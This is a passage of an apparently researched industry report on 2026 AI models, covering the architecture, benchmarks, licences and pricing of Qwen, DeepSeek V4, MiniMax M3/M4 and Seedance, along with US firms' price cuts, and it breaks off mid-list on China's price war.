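Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53 per cent to 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud profit doubles"). AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of this. The cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, but the division that develops the Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion. Qwen therefore makes financial sense mainly if it brings customers to the cloud or helps Alibaba's other services.

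Free models can bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. A developer who builds a product on a small Qwen model may later need more computing power or a stronger model, and Alibaba Cloud sells both. Alibaba told investors that its open-source strategy was turning "ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". By then, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times. Management also said that most of AI's short-term value was in chips and cloud infrastructure, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August earnings call.

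The drawback is that other cloud companies can host an open model too, without having paid to train it. The licence limits this risk. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement if they take in more than $50 million a year. Image input is available only in Alibaba's own version. By contrast, on 14 August Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that runs on a consumer machine, with all its features and a standard open licence.

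Alibaba had kept the Max line closed since its start in January 2025, while Moonshot and Zhipu competed for the lead among open models. Alibaba probably opened Qwen3.8-Max to regain developers' attention, since it promised the weights only days after Moonshot promised K3's.

The change didn't last. The September update was closed, and Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, was closed too. For a million tokens, Alibaba charges $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output. Qwen4-Max is the same total size as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 71 billion parameters per token instead of 95 billion, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On Alibaba's internal office test, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

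Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Its announcement didn't mention the Max weights, but the most likely reason for keeping them closed is commercial. Small open models can attract developers at little risk, while a closed flagship gives customers who want Alibaba's best model a reason to buy it from Alibaba.

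## DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro

DeepSeek published previews of V4 Flash and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and released the official versions on 31 July and 13 August. Both models work only with text and have a context window of a million tokens. V4 Pro became known for completing benchmark tasks at an average cost of $0.06, a thirty-ninth of Claude Opus 5's cost. That comparison was correct when it appeared on 14 August, but DeepSeek raised its prices two days later. In September it replaced V4 Pro in its own service with a smaller and cheaper model.

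### The April previews

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which probably made it the largest open-weight model when it came out, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). It was more than twice the size of V3.2, which DeepSeek had released the previous December. DeepSeek released V4 Pro and V4 Flash as previews under the MIT licence.

The V4 Pro download was 865 gigabytes. The V4 Flash download was 160 gigabytes for 284 billion parameters, or just over half a byte per parameter, because DeepSeek stores each of the experts' weights in four bits.

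*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, compares the two previews. Flash had less factual knowledge than Pro, as expected from its smaller size. Its reasoning was about as good when it could use more tokens, but it did worse than Pro on the hardest agent tasks.

### Attention over a shortened text

Zhipu and Meituan both adopted an attention method from DeepSeek's earlier models. An indexer scores every previous token and attention uses only the highest-scoring ones, but the model must still store data about every token. In V4, DeepSeek shortens the text first, using two kinds of attention layer.

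The first kind, Compressed Sparse Attention, has three steps:

1. It merges the stored data for each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. The entry is a weighted average, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. It also includes data from the previous group, so the groups overlap.
2. An indexer scores the merged entries and selects the best ones.
3. Attention uses the selected entries, plus a small number of the most recent tokens in full detail.

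The second kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges much larger groups. This leaves so few entries that attention can use all of them, along with the most recent tokens, without needing an indexer.

To use invented numbers, if each group had 5 tokens in the first kind of layer and 100 in the second, a million-token text would become 200,000 entries in the first kind and 10,000 in the second. Attention might use 1,000 of the 200,000 entries, but it would use all 10,000 of the others. Standard attention would use all million tokens in every layer. V4 mixes the two kinds, so some layers can pick out particular passages while others use a rough version of the whole text.

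DeepSeek estimates that when processing a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per new token as V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory to store the earlier text. For V4 Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. The savings are smaller for short texts. V4 Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2, so it may need more computation to answer a brief question.

DeepSeek says V4 needs about 2 per cent as much memory as a common attention design, the one that Tencent's Hy3 uses. A million tokens would take up 328 gigabytes in Hy3, and 2 per cent of that is under 7 gigabytes.

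This also helps explain DeepSeek's prices. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, DeepSeek can load the stored data from disk instead of processing that text again. Storing less data per token makes this cheaper. In July, DeepSeek charged less than 1 per cent of V4 Pro's normal input price for stored input.

DeepSeek also changed how layers pass on their results. Most models keep one running total, but V4 keeps several and mixes them between layers. Unrestricted mixing can make training unstable, since totals that grew by 10 per cent per layer would be about 300 times larger after 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the mixing weights to be zero or positive, and each row and column of the weight table to add up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the totals.

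### Specialists first, then one model

DeepSeek post-trained the previews in two stages. It first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning. Next, it combined the specialists' skills in a single model through distillation, training that model on the specialists' outputs.

In DeepSeek's version, the combined model (the student) writes the text, and a specialist (the teacher) supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces this sum over all possible next tokens x:

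Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. The sum is zero if p and q are equal for every token. If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, that token adds 1.15 to the sum, so the student mainly learns to avoid tokens that have a low probability under the teacher.

This method makes a model fairly easy to update. DeepSeek could retrain the agent specialist and repeat the second stage without changing the base model. Most of the summer's improvements were in agent work, which is consistent with this kind of update.

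### Flash gains ten points

V4 Flash rose from 40 to 50 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on the day of the release. Its size and price stayed the same, and it used 12 per cent fewer output tokens to complete the tests.

The table combines the reported gains with each test's weight in the Index. The preview's scores are calculated from those gains, and GDPval-AA's contribution is the ten points minus the other tests' contributions.

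| Test | Preview | Official version | Points added to the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work, chess-style rating) | 1,189 | 1,559 | about 3.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 62% | 79% | 2.7 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 23% | 31% | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 37% | 0.6 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8% | 17% | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience (37% correct in both versions) | about 95% hallucination rate | 84% | 0.5 |
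| SciCode (scientific programming) | 45% | 50% | 0.4 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 63% | 66% | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 0.1 |

The three agent tests account for almost eight of the ten points. On the standard Elo scale, the 370-point gain on GDPval-AA means a judge would prefer the new version's work about 89 per cent of the time.

Flash remains a poor source of facts without a search tool. It answers 37 per cent of AA-Omniscience's obscure questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 84 per cent of the rest, or about 53 per cent of all questions. When it answers, it is right about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for Kimi K3, which declines far more often.

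### Did DeepSeek retrain Pro from the start?

DeepSeek said it had repeated only the post-training for Flash. Flash's unchanged result of 37 per cent on AA-Omniscience supports this, because a model learns most of its facts during pre-training.

For V4 Pro, DeepSeek (2026) announced better agent skills, three levels of reasoning effort and support for OpenAI's programming tool Codex, but did not describe the training. Pro also appears to have kept its base model. Artificial Analysis lists the same 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters as for the preview, and NVIDIA's model card refers readers to the same technical report.

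The one new part in V4 Pro is a module called DSpark, which drafts tokens for speculative decoding, according to NVIDIA. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* notes that Flash has one too. The module is probably why the downloads grew by 3 to 4 per cent, to 893 gigabytes for Pro and 167 for Flash.

Pro was therefore probably a post-training update, as Flash was, though DeepSeek could have trained the base model for longer without changing its size.

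### From 44 to 53

V4 Pro's rise from 44 to 53 on the Intelligence Index overstates its improvement, because the two scores come from different versions of the Index. The preview scored 44 on version 4.1. The official release scored 53 on version 4.1.1, the August revision, which put it ten points behind Claude Opus 5.

The revision raised other models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. GLM-5.2 went from 51 to 53, Qwen3.8-Max from 56 to 58 and Kimi K3 from 57 to 60. If the V4 Pro preview would also have gained two or three points, the real improvement is six or seven points.

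The same adjustment would put V4 Flash at about 52, a point behind V4 Pro. Pro has almost six times as many parameters, and its output cost three times as much per token. Flash was probably the better choice for many customers.

DeepSeek made it hard to check the gains in more detail. As far as Willison (2026) could tell, the company posted Pro's benchmark results only in its official WeChat group, and English-speaking developers saw them through copies on Reddit and Hacker News.

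V4 Pro's result also depends on how much it reasons. On version 5.0.1 of the Index, it scores 23 at maximum effort, 21 at high effort and 13 with reasoning off. Maximum effort takes about 20 minutes per task and high effort about 15, so the last two points take about a third more time.

### How $0.06 compares with $2.34

The bill for a task has three parts:

cost = (N × P_new + S × P_stored + O × P_output) / 1,000,000

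N is the number of new input tokens, S is the number of input tokens that the service has recently stored, and O is the number of output tokens. Each P is the price per million tokens of the corresponding kind.

An agent might read a million tokens during a task, 900,000 of them stored, and write 10,000. The ratio of input to output is about what Artificial Analysis measured for V4 Pro, and the stored share is an assumption based on Moonshot's figure for coding work. The table shows what the task would cost with each of three models if all three used the same number of tokens.

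| Model and price | New input | Stored input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, before 16 August | 4.4¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.9¢ | 5.5¢ |
| V4 Pro, after the rise, off-peak | 6.6¢ | 2.0¢ | 2.0¢ | 10.6¢ |
| V4 Pro, after the rise, peak | 13.2¢ | 4.0¢ | 4.0¢ | 21.1¢ |
| GLM-5.2 | 14.0¢ | 23.4¢ | 4.4¢ | 41.8¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 30.0¢ | 27.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 72.0¢ |

GLM-5.2's output price is only 11 per cent higher than V4 Pro's new peak price, yet the task costs twice as much with GLM-5.2. Nearly all of the difference comes from stored input, for which Zhipu charges six times as much as DeepSeek.

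Claude Opus 5's reported cost of $2.34 per task is 39 times V4 Pro's reported $0.06. Because V4 Pro's figure is rounded to the nearest cent, the true ratio could be from 36 to 43.

But the $0.06 must reflect the old prices, since IT之家 relayed it on 14 August and the new prices took effect on 16 August. The new peak prices were 3 times the old prices for new input, 4.6 times for output and 12 times for stored input. If Artificial Analysis' tasks had the same mix of tokens as the example, V4 Pro's average cost would have risen to about $0.23 at peak times and $0.11 at other times. Opus 5 would then have cost about 10 times as much as V4 Pro at peak times and 20 times as much at other times, rather than 39 times.

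The new prices also explain part of the later thirtyfold rise in cost, to $1.77 per task on version 5.0.1. With the mix in the example, they would raise the cost nearly fourfold, or more if a larger share of the input came from storage.

The ratio of 39 also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Using V4 Pro saved $2.28 per task, which would pay a $60-an-hour programmer for a little over two minutes. If the weaker model's errors take longer than that to find and fix, Opus 5 is cheaper overall.

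### When cheap tokens lead to a large bill

In April, the V4 Pro preview cost $3.48 per million output tokens, less than GLM-5.1 at $4.40 or Kimi K2.6 at $4. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $1,071 with V4 Pro, $948 with Kimi K2.6 and $544 with GLM-5.1. V4 Pro produced 190 million output tokens, among the most of any model tested. At list price, those tokens alone cost about $660, more than the full run with GLM-5.1.

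Flash produced even more tokens, 240 million, but cost only $113 because its prices were much lower. High token use therefore doesn't always make a model expensive, but it can cancel out a moderate price advantage like the one V4 Pro had over GLM-5.1.

Losing the discount on stored input can matter even more. A program that puts the current time at the top of every request would lose almost all of the discount, because no two requests would begin with the same text. The task in the example above would then cost $1.36 with V4 Pro at peak prices, more than six times as much as before. That is nearly twice the 72 cents it would cost with Kimi K3 and a working discount, even though K3's list prices per token are much higher.

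In July, DeepSeek discounted stored input for V4 Flash by 98 per cent, while most of the industry offered 90 per cent. At a 90 per cent discount, the example task would have cost 2.9 cents with Flash instead of 1.9.

### A discount and its reversal

DeepSeek changed its prices several times in 2026. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens, with peak prices before off-peak ones.

| Model and period | New input | Stored input | Output |
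|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, at launch in April | 1.74 | – | 3.48 |
| V4 Pro, in early August | 0.435 | 0.003625 | 0.87 |
| V4 Pro, from 16 August | 1.32 / 0.66 | 0.044 / 0.022 | 3.96 / 1.98 |
| V4 Flash, in early August | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from 16 August | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.014 / 0.007 | 1.32 / 0.66 |
| V4.1 Flash, from September | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.006 / 0.003 | 1.20 / 0.60 |

The day after the April launch, DeepSeek cut the price of stored input to a tenth of its previous level and announced a temporary 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro, according to *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount* (Gülen, 2026). DeepSeek made the discount permanent in May, devtake reported. The prices were unchanged on 5 August, when karozieminski checked them against DeepSeek's documentation for *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (2026).

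The August increase looks smaller against the April prices. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* is right about peak hours, but V4 Pro's new peak output price was only 14 per cent above the launch price, and the off-peak price was 43 per cent below it. DeepSeek had mostly withdrawn a discount on Pro. Flash customers had more reason to complain, because output cost more than twice as much even off-peak. Fortune (2026) noted that both models remained much cheaper than Claude Fable 5.

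DeepSeek said that separate peak prices would help it "allocate resources more reasonably". TechNode reported that peak hours run from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, with a two-hour break at noon, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* limits them to weekdays, for a total of 35 hours a week. Those hours fall in the evening or at night in the United States, so American companies could use V4 Pro at half price throughout their working day, while Chinese companies paid the full price for most of theirs.

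### Models after V4

On 21 August, DeepSeek added an experimental version of V4 Flash that could process images, at the same price. On 10 September, it released V4.1 Flash, which replaced both versions.

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Flash, and can process images. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which read about a hundred times as much as they write. For each token it reads, V4.1 Flash uses about a sixth as many parameters as V4 Pro.

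If it used the same number of tokens, the example task would cost 4.7 cents with V4.1 Flash at peak times and 2.4 cents off-peak. Both are less than it cost with V4 Pro before the August increase. But DeepSeek's cheapest output is still twice as expensive as V4 Flash's was in July.

DeepSeek (2026) wrote that tests by several parties put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro in performance, cost and speed. In DeepSeek's published benchmark results, V4.1 Flash also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some tests. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, found that early outside evidence was stronger for the model's value for money than for a clear lead in ability.

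From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash and charged V4.1 Flash's prices. It had offered the official V4 Pro for 32 days. A company that had tested its software with V4 Pro would get a different model under the same name, as can happen to Alibaba's customers when a snapshot expires. But V4 Pro's weights are public, so the company could run the model itself or buy access from another provider.

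DeepSeek said the arrangement would last until it released V4.1 Pro, but gave no release date. It updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, changing only the weights, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. As of 10 November, DeepSeek's list of releases did not include V4.1 Pro.

DeepSeek may instead move straight to the next generation. In late October, three V5 model names appeared in one of the company's public code repositories, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026). The names suggest that DeepSeek is preparing V5, but they don't indicate how soon the company will release it.

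## MiniMax M3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5

MiniMax M3, released on 1 June 2026, accepts text, images and video but outputs only text, whereas DeepSeek's official V4 models handle only text. M3 scored well below the summer's best models but was cheap. MiniMax also announced a much larger M3 Pro, which it probably released in December as M4. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July, generates video with matching sound and is the only one of the ten models that isn't a language model.

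### Images and video from the first step

A developer can add vision to a finished language model fairly cheaply by attaching an encoder and training the model a little further. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers like those the model uses for words. M3 also has an encoder, with 600 million parameters according to NVIDIA, but MiniMax trained the model on text, images and video together from the start, which developers call native multimodality.

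Much of the benefit seems to come from interleaved data, in which text and images alternate as they do in a manual. If a paragraph explains the diagram above it, a model can use the diagram to better predict the paragraph's words. MiniMax found that such data helped more than people commonly assume. But its announcement has no comparison with an otherwise identical model that learned vision later, so it is hard to say how much native training improved M3.

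MiniMax says its new data system can supply on the order of 100 trillion tokens, about three times what DeepSeek used for V4. NVIDIA writes that M3 trained on about 100 trillion tokens, but MiniMax's figure is for the system's current capacity, so M3's total may be lower.

M3 can operate a computer by looking at its screen. It completed 70 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of this skill, when MiniMax allowed 200 steps per task, and 69 per cent with 100 steps, so most of its failures were not caused by running out of steps. In MiniMax's video tests, M3 received one frame per second, so it could easily miss an event that lasted half a second. It received up to 1,024 frames, or about 17 minutes of video.

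### Reading a million tokens in blocks

M3 has 428 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens. In 57 of its 60 layers, it uses a method called MiniMax Sparse Attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how it works:

1. The model divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A million tokens make about 7,800 blocks.
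2. An indexer scores every earlier token, as in GLM-5. Each block gets the score of its best token, so a single important word can be enough to select a block.
3. Each group of attention heads picks its 16 best blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. Attention uses only the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048.

GLM-5 also selects 2,048 tokens, but it picks them individually and uses the same selection for every head. M3's blocks are less precise but quicker to read from memory, and its groups of heads can attend to different passages.

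On a test model with 109 billion parameters, the method cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens. The model did about as well on benchmarks as one with full attention. The paper's formulas also show where the remaining computation goes. For a text of N tokens:

- full attention: 2 × H × d × N²
- sparse attention: K × c × N² + 4 × H × d × N × 2,048

H is the number of attention heads, K is the number of groups, and d and c are the lengths of the lists of numbers that the heads and the indexer compare, respectively. The last term, for reading the selected blocks, is 4,096/N of the computation required for full attention, or 0.4 per cent at a million tokens. The total is 1/28.4, or 3.5 per cent, and the indexer accounts for almost nine-tenths of it.

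The indexer's computation grows with N², as full attention's does, so the saving can never exceed a factor of about 32, however long the text is. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same kind of limit and notes that a newer method from Alibaba's Qwen team compresses the text before the indexer scans it.

The speedup was smaller than the reduction in computation. On Nvidia's H800 chips, the test model processed its input 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. M3 stores uncompressed data about every token, so it needs much more memory for long texts than DeepSeek's V4 models do.

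### Results, price and licence

M3 scored 44 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 7 points lower than GLM-5.2. MiniMax advertised that M3 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but the margin was only 0.4 points, or about three of the 731 tasks. LabIndex's *MiniMax M3* lists M3's score as 59.0. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, M3 scored 66.0, 15 points lower than GLM-5.2.

M3 did better in a demonstration in which MiniMax gave it about 24 hours to speed up a program that multiplies matrices on Nvidia chips. M3 raised the program's use of the chips' peak capacity from 7.6 to 71.3 per cent, and its best version came on the 145th of 147 attempts. Most other models stopped improving within 30 attempts. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3 open-weight model with a million-token context challenges proprietary leaders* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 finished behind M3 but needed far fewer attempts.

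Codersera's *MiniMax M3 developer guide* (2026) lists M3's regular price as $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, with half off at launch. 全天候科技 reported that MiniMax made the discount permanent within a week and that the model had a mixed reception. At $1.20 per million tokens, M3's output cost about a quarter as much as GLM-5.2's but more than V4 Pro's $0.87. Requests with more than 512,000 input tokens, about half the context window, cost more per token.

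M3's weights are open, but its licence is stricter than GLM-5.2's. According to LabIndex, commercial users must credit MiniMax, and companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need its written permission. Moonshot set the same threshold for Kimi K3, but only for companies that sell access to language models. MiniMax's rule seems to cover other companies too, such as manufacturers and banks.

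### What became of M3 Pro

In July, MiniMax was preparing M3 Pro, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3. The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish the weights. MiniMax sold shares that month to fund the next stage of development. On 26 August it told investors that M3 Pro would have about 3 trillion parameters and be trained with more reinforcement learning on long tasks, according to 每经网's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026).

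MiniMax next released a smaller model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October and said that a Pro version would follow soon (东方财富网, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线 Pro版本将于不久后推出*, 2026). On 3 December, MiniMax released M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters (66 billion active).

M4 is probably M3 Pro under a new name. Its size matches the July reports, and MiniMax lists M3, M3.1 Flash and M4 on its website but not M3 Pro. MiniMax used a fifth as much computation for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, which fits the plan the company described in August. If they are the same model, it came out more than four months after 全天候科技 described it as ready for release.

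Outside China, M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to 刘 (2026), *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. M4's output tokens cost 2.6 times as much as M3's, and it has 2.9 times as many active parameters. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that MiniMax hopes to publish the weights within weeks, once it and outside testers have finished safety evaluations.

### How a prompt becomes a scene with sound

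ByteDance has not disclosed the design of Seedance 2.0, on which Seedance 2.5 builds. But *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), its report on an earlier version, and MiniMax's model card for its video model H3 show how models of this kind work:

1. Encoders turn the prompt and any reference images, clips and recordings into lists of numbers. Those for pictures and sound are heavily compressed.
2. The model starts with random numbers, or noise, in place of the compressed video and soundtrack.
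3. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, estimates how to make the noise a little more like a real clip that fits the prompt and references. It works on picture and sound together, so that a door can slam in the same instant as its bang.
4. The model repeats this step until little noise remains.
5. Decoders turn the result into video frames and audio.

In a common training method, the developer mixes a compressed real clip x with noise e to get z = (1 − t)x + te, where t is between 0 and 1. The model learns to predict e − x, the direction from the clip to the noise, from z. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

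Generating sound and picture together also lets each affect the other. If a user supplies a recording of a speech, the model can match the speaker's lip movements to it. Seedance 1.5 pro has one branch for video and another for audio, with a module that passes information between them. Seedance 2.0 combined the two in a single system, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

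Users refer to their reference files by number in the prompt. In one of ByteDance's examples, a 30-second concert, 18 reference images show the hall, the performers, their instruments and the audience seating. The prompt describes who moves where, what the camera does and when the choir joins in.

### Longer clips and more references

The table compares Seedance 2.5 with Seedance 2.0 and with H3, which MiniMax released on the same day as Seedance 2.5. The prices for Seedance 2.0 and H3 come from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* and Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 review* (2026).

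| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip in one run | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Resolution | 480p or 720p | 4K, as announced in June | 2K (2560 × 1440) |
| Reference files | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 audio clips | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips | Up to 9 on Atlas Cloud |
| Price per second | $0.24 to $0.30 at 720p | None at launch (API still to come) | $0.14 at 2K, $0.10 at 768p |

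The 4K figure comes from The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, which covered the model's first presentation. ByteDance's launch announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), gives no resolution, so the released version may have a lower one.

ByteDance also promises that users can extend a clip into a video several minutes long. But according to its product page, *Seedance 2.5*, they can extend a clip only twice. If each extension adds 30 seconds, as in ByteDance's example, the limit is 90 seconds.

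Seedance 2.5 gives users more control over a scene. They can specify what happens in a given range of seconds, or change only that part of a finished clip. They can also supply a rough 3D animation without colours or textures, and the model follows its camera path and movements. ByteDance acknowledges that complex motion can still look physically wrong and that scenes where several characters interact can be unstable.

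H3 is much cheaper than Seedance 2.0. A 15-second clip costs $2.10 in 2K with H3 and at least $3.60 in 720p with Seedance 2.0, even though the 2K clip has four times as many pixels. To produce 2K, H3 first makes a low-resolution version and then generates the clip again, still using the original references. MiniMax says this recovers details such as small print, which ordinary enlargement software can only approximate. H3 users would have to join two clips to make a continuous 30-second scene, though.

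MiniMax published H3's weights, but the licence excludes the European Union, Britain, South Korea and the United States, as the user Shinku pointed out in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. MiniMax blamed uncertain regulation in those places and said people there could apply for a separate licence.

### Why video models need their own ranking

Arena also ranks video models, by blind votes between pairs of clips. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video board with 1,450 points, 79 more than Google's Veo 3.1, according to ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). Under the chess rating formula, a 79-point lead means voters would prefer Seedance's clip to Veo's about 61 per cent of the time. Seedance led the board for animating still images by 29 points, which means it would win about 54 per cent of votes against the runner-up. Its clips were 720p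 and competed against 1080p ones, so voters probably cared more about movement than sharpness.

ByteDance also asks experts to score clips from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. For motion, 98 per cent of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 3. For following the prompt, only 51 per cent scored 4 or more. Separate scores can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a single vote, but ByteDance designed this test itself, and its choice of qualities affects the results. *Seedance 1.5 pro* notes that some models make people move in slow motion, which looks stable but lifeless, so a test of stability alone would reward them.

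None of these measures puts Seedance 2.5 on the same scale as the other nine models. The Intelligence Index can't score video, and Arena's points can't be compared across separate leaderboards because the chess formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every video model would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Kimi K3's 1,679 points for front-end programming and Seedance 2.0's 1,450 for video come from leaderboards with no models in common, so the difference between those scores is meaningless.

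### Hollywood's complaints

Seedance 2.0 came out in China in early February 2026, and users soon shared realistic clips of famous actors and film characters. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, accusing it of using Disney's characters without permission, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, also protested. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web reported that pressure from Hollywood delayed the model for weeks.

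When ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut, it blocked uploads of images containing real faces or copyrighted characters. This makes copying harder, but users can describe a character in words, so ByteDance would need to check prompts and finished clips too. The block also doesn't address any objections the studios may have to how ByteDance trained the model. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes the studios' films.

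## The price cuts by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI cut the prices of all three of its GPT-5.6 models within two months of announcing them. On 30 July 2026 it cut the price of Luna, the cheapest, by 80 per cent and the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20 per cent. On 21 August it cut the price of Sol, then its best model, by more than 20 per cent for three months. In the same weeks, Google released cheaper Flash models and Anthropic offered a stronger Opus model at the previous Opus price.

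Many journalists attributed the price changes to Chinese competition. Competition from Chinese firms was probably a major reason for the Luna cut. Rivalry with Anthropic explains the Sol cut better, and OpenAI was reportedly considering large cuts a month before Kimi K3 came out.

### What OpenAI charged before and after

OpenAI announced the original prices on 26 June in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. At the time, only a small group of partners could use the models. The table shows how the prices changed, in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of a job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, roughly enough to read 2,500 documents of 3,000 words each and write 500 more.

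| Model and period | Input | Output | Bill for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July | 1.00 | 6.00 | $22.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before 30 July | 2.50 | 15.00 | $55.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | 2.00 | 12.00 | $44.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | 5.00 | 30.00 | $110.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | 4.00 | 20.00 | $80.00 |
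| Kimi K3, July | 3.00 | 15.00 | $60.00 |

The cut lowered the bill for Terra from $55 (10 × $2.50 + 2 × $15) to $44 (10 × $2 + 2 × $12). Terra was already cheaper than K3 before the cut, with a lower input price and the same output price, although an IT之家 article that 凤凰网 carried on 4 August said the cut took Terra's price below K3's.

The order is the same for an agent that reads a million tokens, nine-tenths of them stored, and writes 10,000. OpenAI charges 25% more than its normal input price for text it stores for reuse. Even if this surcharge applied to all the new input, the task would have cost 69 cents on Terra before the cut and 55 cents after it, compared with 72 cents on K3.

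OpenAI described the Sol cut as "over 20%" because input and output prices fell by different amounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists reductions of 20 per cent for input and 33.3 per cent for output. The saving therefore depends on a customer's mix of input and output. It is 27 per cent for the job in the table, but about 23 per cent for the agent, which uses mostly input.

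According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of the context window, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the whole request. After the price cut, that comes to $8 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

OpenAI did not change ChatGPT subscription prices or usage budgets (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). But Luna and Terra used fewer credits than before, so subscribers could do more with those two models before reaching their limits.

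### Cheaper Flash models and an unchanged Opus

Google lowered the prices of Flash, its range of fast, inexpensive models, by replacing older versions with cheaper ones. It introduced Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite in the second half of July. In August it released Gemini 3.7 Flash at about half the price of the previous version, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported on 23 August.

Anthropic didn't cut a price. It launched Claude Opus 5 in July at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.8 and half the price of Fable 5, its most powerful model. In mid-August it cancelled a price increase planned for September on the smaller Sonnet 5, according to a Financial Times article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Sonnet 5's output price stayed at $10 per million tokens, more than twice that of GLM-5.2.

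Opus 5 is a better model than Opus 4.8 at the same token price, but it may cost more per task. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $1.80 for Opus 4.8 in July and $2.34 for Opus 5 in August. It revised its tests slightly in between, which may explain part of the increase.

Customers' bills fell by about a quarter between mid-July and mid-August, according to a Silicon Data token price index that the Financial Times cited. The newspaper attributed part of the fall to OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes. The figure predates the Sol price cut.

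### The price war inside China

Chinese developers had started cutting prices two months before OpenAI did. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, described a price war in the South China Morning Post on 16 June. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had both lowered prices in late May, and other companies followed:

- Xiaomi made its MiMo-V2.5 model 99 per cent cheaper, so the same number of tokens cost a hundredth as much as before.
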